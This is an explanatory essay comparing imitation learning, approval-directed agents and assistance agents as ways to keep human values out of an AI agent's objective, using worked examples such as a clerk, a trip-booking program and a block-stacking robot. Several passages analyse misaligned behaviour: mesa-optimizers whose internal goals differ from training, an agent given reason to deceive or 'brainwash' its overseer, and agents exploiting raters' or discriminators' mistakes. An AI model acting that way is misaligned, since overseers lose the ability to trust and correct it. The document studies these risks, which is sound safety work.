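# Imitation learning as a way to keep human values out of an AI agent's objective

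## Training a system to copy a person

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act by copying someone who already knows how. A computer records the situations a person faces while driving a car, tying a knot or answering letters, and what the person does in each. Training then adjusts the system until it responds to such situations roughly as the person would. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the early successes. Its neural network, with a single hidden layer of five units, learned to turn images into driving actions and went on to steer a vehicle across North America.

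Most engineers use imitation for convenience, since showing a robot how to tie a knot is easier than writing a formula that scores knots. Imitation also interests people who worry about the safety of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps), because agents are usually trained to raise a chosen score, and that score may leave out what its designers cared about. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the familiar example of a content recommender. Its designers want it to benefit users, but nobody defines "benefit", so they measure time spent on the platform instead. Content that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well. An agent trained to copy a person needs no such score, so nobody has to write down what is good. The hope is that human values can stay in the person and out of the agent's objective.

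### Policies, rewards and objectives

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given what has happened so far. The rule may be partly random, which allows it to describe people, who are not consistent. Suppose a clerk who receives an unusual refund request asks a manager nine times out of ten and otherwise approves it alone. The clerk's policy in that situation is to ask with probability 0.9 and approve with probability 0.1. If a system learns from the clerk's records, the clerk is the demonstrator and the system is the imitation learner.

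In reinforcement learning, the main alternative to imitation, an agent tries things out, receives rewards (numbers that rate a situation or an action) and shifts towards the policy with the highest expected total reward. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. For a reinforcement learner it is the expected total reward, and for an imitation learner it is some measure of mismatch between its behaviour and the demonstrator's.

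The imitation learner's objective includes almost nothing about what makes behavior good. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) treats any reward in the environment as inaccessible to the learner. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the demonstrator to follow any policy, even one that performs the task badly. It judges the finished learner by a reward, but the learner never observes that reward. Training a system to copy a careless clerk would therefore use the same formula as training it to copy a scrupulous one, with different records of what the clerk did.

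### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which treats copying as a prediction problem. The engineer collects pairs, each made of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The engineer then trains a model, now usually a neural network, that takes a situation and outputs a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the actions the demonstrator took. In use, the system draws an action at random according to the model's predicted probabilities for the current situation, the world changes, and the cycle repeats. The random draw is needed to copy the variation in the demonstrator's behaviour. If a clerk usually but not always asks the manager, a system that always took the most likely action would ask every time.

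The usual measure of error is the log loss. For a policy π and N recorded pairs it is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

that is, minus the average log-probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A recorded action to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. Probability 0.5 adds 0.69, probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and the loss is infinite if the model had ruled the action out.

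This can recover a 90/10 split even though, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, the learner receives only the action the demonstrator chose. A record contains "asked the manager", never "90% likely to ask the manager". The split can be recovered because log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, which means that the expected loss is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Over many similar requests, a model that gives "ask" probability 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33. One that gives it 0.99 averages 0.47, because the one case in ten where the clerk went ahead alone adds a large loss. A model that gives each action probability 0.5 averages 0.69.

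### What the loss measures

The extra loss above 0.33 has a name. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the two. Let p be the clerk (0.9 ask, 0.1 go ahead) and q the overcautious model (0.99 ask, 0.01 go ahead). From clerk to model:

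KL(p‖q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.01) = −0.09 + 0.23 = 0.14 nats.

From model to clerk:

KL(q‖p) = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.1) = 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 nats.

The first figure is exactly the gap between the two losses above, 0.47 against 0.33, and the general case takes one line. In a given situation, write d for the demonstrator's policy and π for the learner's. The expected log loss is

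−Σₐ d(a) log π(a) = −Σₐ d(a) log d(a) + Σₐ d(a) log( d(a) / π(a) ).

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the person is and does not depend on the learner. The second is KL(d‖π), the divergence from demonstrator to learner. Lowering the log loss therefore lowers this divergence by the same amount, and the best possible learner matches the person's probabilities. Osa and colleagues extend the argument to whole sequences of behaviour. If the world responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it, the probabilities of the world's responses cancel, and only differences in action probabilities remain. However, the average covers only situations the demonstrator reached, so it does not measure how closely the learner matches the person if it ends up in others.

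One reason to minimise KL(d‖π) rather than KL(π‖d) is that it can be minimised using recordings of the demonstrator. KL(d‖π) is averaged over the demonstrator's actions, which the recordings contain. Minimising KL(π‖d) would require knowing how likely the demonstrator was to take each of the learner's actions, which the recordings do not show. In 2018, Osa and colleagues knew of no imitation method that minimised KL(π‖d) exactly.

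The order of the arguments in the divergence also affects the resulting copy. If a model never approves a request alone, KL(d‖π) is infinite, although the reverse divergence is only 0.11. Cloning therefore strongly penalises a model for omitting anything the demonstrator does, including lapses, but penalises it much less for adding new actions. Suppose a model matches the clerk except that it assigns 1% probability to an action the clerk would never take. KL(d‖π) is then 0.01, while the reverse divergence is infinite.

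### Inferring a reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same records but looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be optimal, or nearly so. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between how an expert acts and why. The method then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward it has found.

The extra step of inferring a cost from demonstrations can be worthwhile, because a direct mapping from situations to actions gives a robot less guidance in a new place. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose engineers used expert demonstrations to recover a cost for placing a foot on each kind of terrain. Because the cost depended on features of the terrain, the robot could plan its steps on ground that the expert had never shown it.

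But the detour puts an explicit statement of what is good back into the machine, which is the thing imitation was supposed to avoid, and the statement may be wrong. Levine notes that behaviour alone cannot settle both what an agent wants and what it believes, since many pairings of a goal with a model of the world produce the same conduct. The clerk who asks the manager may care about the rules, or may care only about keeping the job and believe that someone audits unusual refunds. A system that inferred the wrong one of these would go on to pursue it competently. Cloning never has to choose between them, as it needs only the action. (Two other kinds of agent draw on the person differently again: an assistance agent acts on preferences that it infers, and an approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest.)

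Osa and colleagues observe that when behaviour is deliberate and far-sighted, the most compact description of the policy may be as the solution to a planning problem. They offer this as advice about when to prefer inverse reinforcement learning. It also suggests that if training favours compact ways of predicting a person who plans, a cloning system might end up with something like a planner inside.

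### Language models as copies of many writers

Many AI systems learn by imitating people, and language models are the largest example today. In *How common is imitation?*, a post on his AI control blog, Christiano points out that object-recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, although their builders rarely describe the work that way.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of mostly human writing. This is behavioural cloning with log loss, where the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states this equivalence formally. Pretraining reduces the divergence from human writing to the model.

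A pretrained language model learns by imitating many people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe such a model as a mixture over authors. In effect, it samples a possible writer, weighted by how well that writer fits the text so far, and then samples what that writer would write next. A short prompt could come from almost anyone, while a long personal narrative narrows the possibilities to close to one person. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, had already argued that a model can infer properties of the likely author, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences influence the text it generates.

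A present-day chatbot is not an imitation learner in the strict sense. After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and earn rewards, which makes it less like the people whose writing it learned from. Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after instruction tuning on five collections of dialogue. Before tuning, real human replies were about as predictable to the models as their own replies, but after tuning, the models' own replies were very predictable to them and human replies much less so. The system envisaged in the proposal to copy a person is therefore closer to a pretrained model, ideally one with a known demonstrator, than to a chatbot.

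### What training selects for and what the system computes

We cannot infer from the training objective that a finished imitation learner has the goal of matching the demonstrator, or that it has no goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. For example, a designer searched for a bottle cap shape that keeps water in, but the cap itself runs no search and has no goal.

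Reinforcement learning shows the same gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) stresses that a policy can reliably collect high reward without representing reward at all. Training can also produce a system that pursues something slightly different from what training scored. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to head for doors or for red things, and its training record would look the same either way.

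Some trained systems may contain an internal planner, a process that compares possible actions by their predicted results. If the planner searches by an objective of its own, the system is called a mesa-optimizer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses a small example, a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network plans through a process in which competing stretches of path inhibit one another until one prevails. Training penalized the network 0.1 reward per step, but the values encoded inside it do not depend on plan length. The network still favours short paths because of how the planning process works. The network is tiny and the mismatch is harmless, but the network learned to plan without being programmed to, and its planning is guided by values that differ from the training reward.

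That network was not copying anyone, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that the same thing can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. The argument is only about what is possible, and leaves open how often this happens or what it would take. Log loss cannot show whether it has happened, because it depends only on the model's output probabilities. A model trained to copy the clerk might have learned to associate unusual requests with asking the manager, or it might forecast what the manager would say and choose accordingly. The two models could score the same on every recorded request and still act differently on a new one.

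The case for imitation therefore depends on whether values stay out of both the objective and the learner. Values may enter the objective because somebody must still choose whom to copy, and because people will want copies that do better than the original. They may also reappear in the learner without anyone writing them into the objective, because the person it learned to predict had goals and made plans.

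## Where the values sit in imitation, approval and assistance

Approval-directed agents and assistance agents, like imitation learners, leave the question of what is good to a person. The designs differ in what they learn about that person and how they use that information, and much of the argument over their safety is about the use.

### Three decision rules

| Agent | How it picks an action | What it maximises when it acts | What it learns about the person |
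|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner | Draws at random from π, its model of what she would do here | Nothing | What she does |
| Approval-directed agent | Takes the action *a* with the highest E[V(*a*)], where V(*a*) is the rating she would give it | Predicted rating | What she would say about each action |
| Assistance agent | Takes the action *a* with the highest Σ P(θ) U(*a*, θ), summed over her possible preferences θ | Expected utility | What she wants, usually inferred from what she does |

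An imitation learner never ranks the actions. A wise action and a foolish one differ, for this rule, only in how often she takes them. (This describes the design. A trained network might still compare actions internally.)

Christiano proposed the approval rule in *Approval directed agents*. The agent estimates the rating an overseer would give each action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the agent works from predictions, the overseer seldom rates anything in practice. The overseer's values enter through the ratings, so the ratings have to reflect everything that matters. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while the overseer knows whether it is sound. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent drives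 across. If the overseer gives a detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, the agent takes the detour.

An approval-directed agent scores plans by the rating a person would give them now, before it acts. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, follows the researcher Abram Demski in explaining why the timing matters. An agent that maximises a person's eventual verdict has a reason to deceive her or change her mind. If it uses her present judgement instead, "brainwash her" scores badly because she objects to it today. But nobody can read every plan an agent considers, so the agent needs a learned substitute for her, and Byrnes lists the gap between the substitute and the person as an unsolved problem.

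Designers can also use approval as a training reward. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner discussed a scheme that gives an agent two rewards at each step, one for how well it did the task and one for how sensible people think its action is in the long run. The raters therefore supply the long-term judgement.

The assistance rule comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a human who knows what she wants and a robot that does not, in which both receive the human's reward. The paper distinguishes this from the robot adopting her desires. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that she wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. Its objective, to do well by her, stays fixed while it learns what that involves. The paper also shows that when the robot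 can learn nothing more before acting, its best policy is the one that suits the average of her possible preferences, weighted by their probabilities.

### Ann and the night bus

Suppose a program books a trip that Ann makes regularly. She takes the train 70% of the time and the plane 30%. There is also a night bus, which she has never thought of but would rate above both.

The imitation learner books the train seven times in ten and the plane the other three. It never books the bus, because Ann never has. The approval-directed agent books the bus every time, if the bus is on its list of options and it has learned enough about Ann to predict her rating.

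The assistance agent has narrowed Ann's preferences down to two possibilities:

| | She wants to save money (probability 0.6) | She wants to save time (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Plane | 3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Night bus | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |

The agent books the plane, but a small change in what it infers about Ann would change its choice. If the probability of "saves money" rose from 0.6 to 0.65, it would book the train, and at 0.7 it would book the bus.

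It could also ask Ann. It would then book the bus or the plane depending on her answer, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the bother lowers Ann's utility by less than 3 points. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, count this as a main advantage of assistance over the usual training on human ratings, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant. An imitation learner asks questions only where its demonstrator would.

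The agent needs some way to arrive at the 0.6. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the robot updates its probabilities after each human action, and notes that the size and direction of the update depend on the human's entire policy. A train ticket is therefore evidence about what Ann wants only if the agent assumes something about what she would have bought if she had wanted something else. If the agent assumes that she knows only about the train and the plane, her train trips suggest that she wants to save money. If it assumes that she has considered the bus, the same trips are evidence against this, since the bus is cheaper. Ann may also have no stable trade-off for the agent to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning and training on human ratings both assume that a reward or utility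 function models people's preferences well.

I'm not sure which program Ann should want. If she mainly wants to save money, as her liking for the bus suggests, the assistance agent keeps choosing her worst option. If she would rate the bus highly but then fail to sleep during the trip, the approval-directed agent keeps choosing a mistake that she endorsed. Measured by the assistance agent's utilities, the imitation learner averages 5.1 if she wants to save money and 6.5 if she wants to save time. It isn't the best in either case, but it does better than the plane in the first (3) and the bus in the second (1). This result depends partly on the numbers in this example, although a copy will usually avoid the extremes if the person does.

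### When Ann's values change

Now suppose that Ann has a baby and starts to care much more about time than money. Everything else stays the same, including the records and the trained models.

The imitation learner will keep booking the train 70% of the time until Ann's new trips enter the records and someone retrains it. If it learned from 100 old trips and Ann now always flies, then after 20 new trips the plane's share of the records is 50 out of 120, or 42%. The learner could adapt sooner if the old records showed Ann responding to similar pressures, because it would then have learned something about how she decides as well as her past choices. For example, if she used to fly whenever her calendar showed an early evening at home, it will book flights when her calendar is full of early evenings.

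The correct answer for the approval-directed agent changes immediately, because the rule refers to the rating Ann would give, and she would now rate the plane highest. But the agent's prediction of her rating has not changed, so it keeps booking the bus until it gets new evidence. A single complaint might be enough if the predictor understands language.

The assistance agent was already booking the plane and continues to do so. This suits Ann by luck, because the agent's probabilities don't change until she acts. Suppose it assumes that someone who wants to save money flies one time in ten and someone who wants to save time flies six times in ten. After Ann flies once, the probability that she wants to save money falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the expected utility of the plane rises from 5.8 to 8.6. These changes would not be visible from the bookings alone, since the agent books the plane before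 and after.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human's preferences as fixed, so an assistant built on their model would weigh an old trip as heavily as a recent one. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the preferences change from round to round. They give learning procedures for the human and the assistant that together guarantee, over many rounds, about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. They also prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The guarantee requires that the assistant observe the reward after every round and that the preferences not react to what the assistant did earlier, so it would not cover a booking program that gradually gave Ann a taste for flying.

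A designer does not have to rewrite an objective in any of the three designs when Ann's values change, as they would for a program built to minimise the fare. All three designs keep a fixed statement of her values out of the machine, so this is not an advantage specific to imitation. The imitation learner differs from the other two because its decision rule does not search for the action with the highest score.

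### Act-based agents

Christiano nevertheless groups imitation learners and approval-directed agents with narrow value learners, and calls them all "act-based" agents. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a narrow learner as one that learns the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner would work out what the person wants from the long-term future and could pursue it without her, perhaps by steps she would never have chosen. An assistance agent can be either kind. It is act-based if it learns that Ann wants to reach a meeting by nine, but not if it concludes that she would be happier in another career and begins to arrange one.

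The approaches in this group are all concerned with what the person would want done next. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after a long search. An act-based agent is meant to serve a person's short-term preferences on reflection.

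Christiano argues that act-based agents tolerate rough errors. Even a vague idea of people is enough to predict that the user would not kill herself, approve of being killed or want it as a step towards anything. Many inexact interpretations of her preferences are therefore acceptable, and an agent using any of them would tend to check with her and avoid manipulating her, which allows her to correct it. *Approval directed agents* describes a milder case, in which an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly and the agent becomes lackadaisical, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal might become an opponent.

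This is plausible for errors that affect typical actions, but less convincing for rare errors combined with a search. Suppose both of Ann's act-based programs misjudge one fraudulent ticket site. The imitation learner chooses the site with probability 0.01 and loses one fare in a hundred. The approval-directed agent predicts a slightly higher rating for the site than for the night bus, so it uses the site for every trip. The more options an agent compares, the more likely it is to have overrated the one with the highest prediction. Christiano accepts part of this. He writes that an agent maximising approval might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because she does not understand them, and he hopes to prevent this by having her judgement govern the agent's internal steps as well.

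A predictor might also learn the wrong generalisation, for example that people take and approve of whatever actions maximise a utility function that isn't quite theirs. Christiano replies that a prediction that ends with the user dead is comically bad, so what matters is how hard it would be for the system to notice this. That seems right but incomplete, since the mistake is obvious to us partly because we are people predicting people.

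He concedes the more basic drawback that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. Suppose the booking program's own forecast shows that a strike will probably stop tomorrow's trains, and Ann doesn't know this. A copy of Ann would book the train. An approval-directed agent would do better only if Ann, given time to think, would find out about the strike. An assistance agent could simply use the forecast. Byrnes extends the objection to an agent inventing futuristic nanotechnology, whose plans involve concepts its supervisor has never heard of. Neither she nor a faithful model of her could judge those plans.

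Christiano thinks this limit also helps make act-based agents robust, since they do not carry out clever plans that their users cannot follow. He suggests that users need only be close to the agent in ability. Users can spend days on a decision that the agent makes in seconds, delegate it to people they trust, and use other AI systems for help.

The one direct comparison so far favours assistance, but not because of the foresight limit. Laidlaw and colleagues built helpers for the game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house from a plan that the helper cannot see. They trained one helper to imitate an experienced human helper and another to play the assistance game. With a simulated builder, the imitation-trained helper built about 3% of the house and saved the builder about 4 actions out of 245. The assistance-trained helper built 26% and saved about 65. Human participants rated the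 imitation-trained helper's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-trained helper's at 3.1 and an expert human's at 4.0, so a faithful copy of the expert would have been rated above the assistance-trained helper. The imitation-trained helper probably failed because it was a poor copy, with only nine recorded sessions of human help to learn from after its general pretraining. The assistance-trained helper also had an advantage that Ann's program would lack, because the designers could score every block against the finished plan during its training.

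### Where approval shades into imitation

The boundary between approval and imitation is not firm, even though the two have separate rules. If Ann considered every option at length before each booking and took the one she rated highest, a perfect copy of her would book the night bus, just as the approval-directed agent does. *Approval directed agents* makes a similar point. If the agent knows exactly how the overseer will rate each action, the overseer can rate her preferred action 1 and the rest 0, and the agent will do what she would have told it to do.

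Approval-direction can be described as imitation of an unusual demonstrator, a deliberate Ann who considers every option and takes the one she rates highest. An approval-directed agent can therefore take actions that the ordinary Ann, and so a copy of her, would not have thought of. It may also be less safe. If Ann's ratings contain mistakes then so does her behaviour, and predicting her actions is as error-prone as predicting her ratings. But Ann mostly thinks of familiar options, which she judges fairly reliably, and a copy of her inherits this narrow range. A search for the highest rating can go outside that range, where her ratings may be less reliable. On this view the danger comes from how widely the agent searches, and the deliberate Ann would face it too if she really did consider every option.

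Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, is hard to classify as either imitation or assistance. Engineers often use it only to reproduce what the demonstrator did, and don't expect the inferred reward to hold elsewhere. Christiano's *Against mimicry* treats this as a sensible fallback when a system cannot match a person exactly. The system can maximise either an inferred reward over outcomes or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

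Inverse reinforcement learning can produce different behaviour from cloning. Suppose the booking program handles trains well but fills in every airline form incorrectly. A behavioural clone tries to book a flight 30% of the time and fails. A program using inverse reinforcement learning infers that Ann gets a decent result from either, so it always books the train. This makes it more useful to Ann, although it imitates her less closely. Its purpose is still imitation, but whether values stay out of the objective depends on its decision rule, which is much closer to the assistance agent's because the program maximises an inferred reward.

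An error in the inferred reward can stay hidden as long as the system only reproduces behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning rewards give a high reward to situations in which a person expects good things later, even if nothing good is happening yet. Such a method could conclude from Ann's train trips that she likes railway platforms. A program that reproduces her trips will do no harm, because it will put her on platforms about as often as she would go there herself, but one that maximises the inferred reward might leave her on a platform.

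### What the designers still choose

Designers make value judgements before training begins, even if the training formula doesn't state what is good. The most obvious is their choice of demonstrator. When they choose the people a translation system will copy, they also choose those people's standards of tact and accuracy. The same formula could train a booking program to copy Ann, her accountant or a travel agent on commission.

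What the records include can matter just as much. Suppose Ann's employer paid for 40 of 100 recorded trips and she flew on 25 of those, but she flew on only 5 of the 60 she paid for herself. Overall, she flew on 30% of her trips. If the records omit who paid, the program will book flights for 30% of her private trips, though Ann would fly on only 8% of them. Even though every booking in the records is genuine, the designer's choice of what counts as part of the situation affects how much of Ann's own money the program spends.

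An imitator's behavior also depends on the demonstrator's circumstances. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one model to imitate people who built houses alone and another to imitate people who built with a helper, then had both models build alone. After 20 minutes, the first model had completed 58% of the house on average and the second 71%.

People also behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that has watched her then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that took this as her ordinary behaviour would infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one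 of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples but signals to the robot to make 50 of each. An imitation learner trained on that session would copy her signal as though it were her normal behaviour.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the demonstrator deliberately do the task in a way the system can copy. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* observes that researchers already do something similar when they pick tasks and methods within reach of their systems. The approach is attractive because all the optimisation remains in the human's decisions. But if Ann gets her best fares by haggling over the phone and the program can only fill in forms, she will demonstrate filling in forms, and the program will learn a less effective way to save her money. Designers must also decide which differences between the program's behaviour and the demonstration count as errors.

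The other two designs also involve choices. *Abstract approval-direction* notes that a formal version of the approval rule needs a definition of "the operator" and of "upon reflection". Both definitions matter, because someone who reflected for a few hours might give different answers from someone who reflected for years and came out with different priorities. For an assistance agent, designers have to specify the preferences that a person might have. Ann's program considered only money and time. If she gave up flying because of the climate, it could only interpret her train tickets as a way to save money, and it would soon book her on the night bus because that was cheaper. An imitation learner needs no such list, and it would copy her and stop booking flights once its records included the new trips.

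## What counts as a faithful copy

The main safety argument for imitation is about behaviour. In Christiano's words, the copy "never does anything you wouldn't do". If Ann would never forge an expense claim to pay for a flight, a copy of Ann won't either, even if nobody foresaw forged expense claims and forbade them. The copy also won't attempt an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless Ann would.

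Christiano first answers some easier objections. A person is never in a machine's situation, but she could operate the machine by remote control, and the copy can predict what she would do at the controls. If the machine has sensors that she lacks, it can use their readings to help predict what she would do. He takes more seriously the objection that most machines cannot copy a person exactly at any rich task, so somebody has to say which inexact copy is best.

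### A robot that can only stack blocks slowly

In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks. In 95% of attempts she finishes the tower in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs 10 seconds to build the same tower, but it can also drop the blocks in a way that looks almost exactly like her failures. We would like the robot to build the tower slowly rather than reproduce her failures.

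The usual measures of similarity do not favour this. Here are four of them for three robots:

| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing what the person does on a given attempt | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| KL divergence from robot to person | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
| KL divergence from person to robot | infinite | infinite | infinite |
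| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

Let *f* be the share of attempts in which the robot fails. Failing is the only thing both of them can do, so the chance of a match is 0.05 × *f*, which is highest when the robot always fails. The KL divergence from robot to person is

f ln(f/0.05) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/0).

This is infinite if the robot ever succeeds slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, it is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

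Behavioural cloning tries to reduce the divergence from the person to the robot. This divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person stacks fast and the robot cannot. An engineer might drop the infinite term, since training cannot change it. But the remainder is 0.05 ln(0.05/f), where f is the robot's probability of failing, and it is lowest when the robot always fails.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is finite, but it equals 0.95 for every *f* from 0.05 upwards, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that completes 95% of its towers from one that drops them all. Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to tell from the person when it always fails. But a judge who sees a single attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, guesses right 97.5% of the time whether the robot fails always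 or only 5% of the time.

The promise also forbids the behaviour we want, since stacking slowly and successfully is something the person never does.

Michael Cohen is not persuaded, as he explains in the discussion under his post *Just Imitate Humans?*. He expects a good approximation to ideal prediction to learn everything a person can do that it can learn, and he regards wanting a robot that simply solves the task as wanting a safe and more capable kind of AI. This is a fair reply when the machine can take every action the person can, as a program that types text can, and only lacks data. It doesn't help the robot, which can't build a tower in 3 seconds however many examples it sees.

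Many learners are in the robot's position. Researchers call a learner misspecified if none of the policies it could learn matches the demonstrator's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at a junction as a human driver can. Demonstrating by remote control doesn't fully solve this, because two robots of the same make differ through manufacturing flaws and wear. Language models can have the same problem. Rohatgi and colleagues mention models too small to represent all the text on the internet, and small models trained to copy larger ones.

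### Deciding which differences matter

A designer can get the robot to stack slowly by assigning a penalty to each kind of difference. Suppose replacing a fast tower with a slow one adds 1 point, and replacing a tower with a collapsed pile, or the reverse, adds 10. The distance between robot and person is the lowest average penalty for turning her behaviour into the robot's. The robot that fails 5% of the time is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points away from her, and the robot that always fails is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points away.

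If the penalty is 10 points for slowness and 1 for collapse, the ranking reverses and the copy that always fails comes first. Those penalties could be sensible on an assembly line where a late tower blocks the next one and a missing tower doesn't. The recordings of the person are the same in both cases, so the designer can't use them to choose the penalties. That choice depends on what the towers are for, which is a judgement about values.

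Even with the first set of penalties, a robot that never drops a block does worse than one that drops the pile one time in twenty. Its total penalty is 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, because it fails to copy her failures. To favor this robot, the designer would have to remove the penalty for succeeding where she would have failed, and the measure would then be at least partly a score for outcomes.

### Proposed repairs

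*Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, an Arbital page by jessicat (2016), proposes training rules that give more weight to some aspects of behaviour than to others. One method is to match only certain averages. If a person answers a question with a number, a system can learn a bell curve with the same mean and variance as her answers, and draw its own answers from that. If she always answers either 0 or 100, equally often, most of the system's answers will lie in between, and nearly a third will be below 0 or above 100. In the block-stacking example, an engineer could match only the share of attempts that end in a standing tower, and the robot would stack slowly 95% of the time.

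Engineers can also add a rule like this to log loss. According to the wiki page, the sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper, so a perfect copy still gets the best expected score. The relative weights don't change the ideal result for a learner that can copy the person perfectly, but they determine which parts of her behaviour a less capable learner fails to copy.

Copying selectively might also take less work. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai worries that a predictor has to model irrelevant details of a person, such as an image that happens to trigger a memory, whereas an agent with a goal models people only as closely as the goal requires. Cohen answers that the predictor only has to model people in the situations they will be in. Limiting the situations reduces the work, but it doesn't explain how to make the predictor model a person's values and reasoning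 rather than her quirks.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* changes what the person does instead. Christiano describes a game between a person, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made each attempt. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task, while training rewards Arthur for passing as Hugh. With the blocks, Eva soon learns that towers built in 3 seconds come from Hugh, so he slows down to 10 seconds. Arthur can now match him by stacking slowly, but dropping the blocks would reveal that the attempt wasn't Hugh's.

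The game can only teach tasks within what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur will not learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand what Eva has learned. In a video game described in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Eva learns that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars it cannot catch and scores few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in other ways. Hugh can fix this if he stops collecting stars. He could easily discover Eva's rule if it were a short list of weights, but perhaps not if Eva were a large network. Cohen thinks the scheme does no better than plain imitation.

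The remaining option is Christiano's fallback, which is to maximise a rater's score for how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the human's. A sensible rater would score a slowly built tower above a collapsed one. But this is the approval rule with the rater judging only resemblance, and a search over many actions can still find the ones that the rater overrates.

Matching a few averages does not turn imitation into approval in this way, because the system draws its action at random and never ranks the options. The wiki page also describes a version that infers a reward from the person's behaviour and then pursues it noisily, which reintroduces search. The page's author is unsure how safe this would be, since a system that does a task differently from a person may do it dangerously. Meeting halfway is a mixed case. Arthur is trained to maximise Eva's verdict, so it could exploit Eva's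 mistakes for a while, but Eva keeps learning and soon recognises any trick that only Arthur uses. Hugh still decides how to do the task.

### Errors that compound

Each attempt at the blocks is independent of the others, but a driver makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects the next situation. Suppose a clone of a careful driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the road. The careful driver never drove there, so the records contain no example of how she would steer back, and the clone may drift further.

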